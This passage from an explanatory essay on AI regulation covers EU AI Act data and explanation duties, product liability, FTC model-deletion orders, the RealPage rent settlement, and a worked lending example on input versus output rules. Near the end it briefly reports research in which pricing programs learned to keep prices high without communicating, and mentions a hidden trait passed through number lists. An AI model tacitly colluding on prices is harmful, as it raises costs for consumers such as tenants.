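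California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the rules generally require businesses to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person. But they apply only where software substantially replaces human judgement. A lender could avoid them by having an employee analyse every case, provided that employee understands the software's output and has the power to change it.

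### Data duties and explanations in Europe

The European Union's AI Act regulates inputs more directly. Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, including most that judge creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Their training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also state what they assume the data measure. Under that rule, the makers of the US health-care program would have had to write down that they were using cost as a measure of medical need, which might have led somebody to question that choice.

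Article 10 also requires developers to look for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination. Under strict conditions, it lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find those biases. That could help them avoid the gaps in demographic data that weaken New York's hiring audits.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

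Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The company using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed, and it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 until those rules apply.

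Europeans already have a similar right under the GDPR when a decision is fully automated. In a 2025 case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's highest court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to show how different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what a black-box test reveals.

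The new Product Liability Directive deals with injuries. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products, including software, sold from then on. Someone claiming compensation must normally prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient a dangerous dose, she probably cannot show what went wrong inside the model.

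Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that the pump was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused her harm. The court then presumes whichever point she has shown to be likely, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

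This partly answers Bathaee's concern about causation, and claimants do not have to prove intent. But the directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data files, not discrimination or purely financial loss, so a borrower who is refused a loan cannot claim under it. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make other AI claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

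### Deleting a model

A regulator that finds harm in how a company collected data can make the company delete its model as well as the data. Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, misled users about its use of face recognition and kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to delete those photos and any models it had developed with them. In 2022 the FTC imposed a similar order on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected information from children without their parents' consent.

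Deletion orders include the model because a company that deletes only the data keeps most of what it gained by taking them. The lender could erase the borrowers' account histories after training and keep using the model trained on them. An order to delete the model removes that gain and deters other companies from making the same purchase.

Deleting a model is a proportionate remedy when most of its training data were wrongly obtained. It is harder to defend for a large language model that learned from trillions of words, only some of which came from pirated books. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy its pirated files but not its models. Deleting a model also does nothing directly for the people whose data the company took, and it does not prevent output harm, because the lender could buy new account histories from willing borrowers, train again and refuse the same 600 people.

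Regulators must also find out what a company trained on. A California law requires generative AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, but xAI has sued to block it. The trial court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block. Rules about inputs can face constitutional challenges too.

### Limiting the data that set rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that it helped competing landlords keep rents high by pooling their private data. The higher rent is an output harm to tenants, even though the landlords supplied the data willingly and the data could be accurate.

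Suppose two landlords each have 100 flats. At $1,500 a month, each fills 95 and collects $142,500. If only one raises the rent to $1,650, it loses tenants to the other, fills 80 flats and collects $132,000. If both raise it, each fills 90 and collects $148,500. Raising the rent therefore pays only if the other landlord does the same. The data matter because software with access to both landlords' current leases can make it safe for each to raise the rent.

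The settlement that the department proposed in November 2025 limits both training data and run-time input. RealPage may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old, which makes them a poor guide to competitors' current rents. The settlement also requires changes to features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents.

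This input rule is aimed at an output harm, and it seems sensible. An output rule would require a court to decide what the rent on each flat should have been. Banning the algorithms would be simpler, and *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* mentions a Colorado bill that would have stopped landlords from using any algorithm to set rents. But the bill would also have banned software that uses only data on a landlord's own vacancies.

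However, limiting inputs may not be enough. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high in a simulated market. The programs saw only each other's past prices and did not communicate, so a ban on sharing private data would not have stopped them.

### What the rules would cost the lender

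Suppose a legislature bans postcodes from lending models, but the lender's ledger is still faulty. The model can no longer single out the affected district, so it treats all 1,200 steady earners alike. The ledger records 1,100 of them, or 91.7 per cent, as having repaid. That is just above the 90 per cent cut-off, so the lender approves them all, including the 200 people harmed by the ledger.

The ban works here by luck, because it spreads the error over everybody instead of removing it. If the cut-off were 92 per cent, the lender would refuse every steady earner in both groups under the ban. Correcting the ledger would raise the prediction to 95 per cent and protect them at either cut-off. A duty to check the data, like the one in the AI Act, is therefore a better remedy for this kind of harm than a list of forbidden facts, although the lender would need time to compare the ledger with the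 cash receipts.

Now suppose the ledger is correct and the legislature requires group B's approval rate to be at least four-fifths of group A's. The table shows three ways to comply.

| What the lender does | Approved in A | Approved in B | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and breaks the rule | 800 | 400 | 60 |
| Approves everybody | 1,000 | 1,000 | 220 |
| Also approves 240 irregular earners, all from group B | 800 | 640 | 108 |
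| Refuses 300 steady earners from group A | 500 | 400 | 45 |

Approving everybody is the most expensive option. Approving only group B's irregular earners is cheaper, but it is disparate treatment because it treats people with identical finances differently based on their group. Refusing 300 reliable borrowers is levelling down, which hurts them without helping anyone. An output rule therefore has to set a numerical target and limit how companies may meet it.

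The lender can also comply by looking for facts that distinguish people with irregular incomes who repay reliably from those who don't. It knows far more than a legislator about which facts those might be. An output rule gives it a reason to look for them, while a list of forbidden inputs does not and could even ban the fact that would help.

Rules on outputs are hard to justify where nobody can say what the right output would be, as with rents. They also come too late to prevent harms from collecting the data. But some flaws can't be found by inspecting the data, such as the preference for wolves carried by the number lists. A duty to check records would miss these flaws, so a regulator would have to require tests of the finished model.
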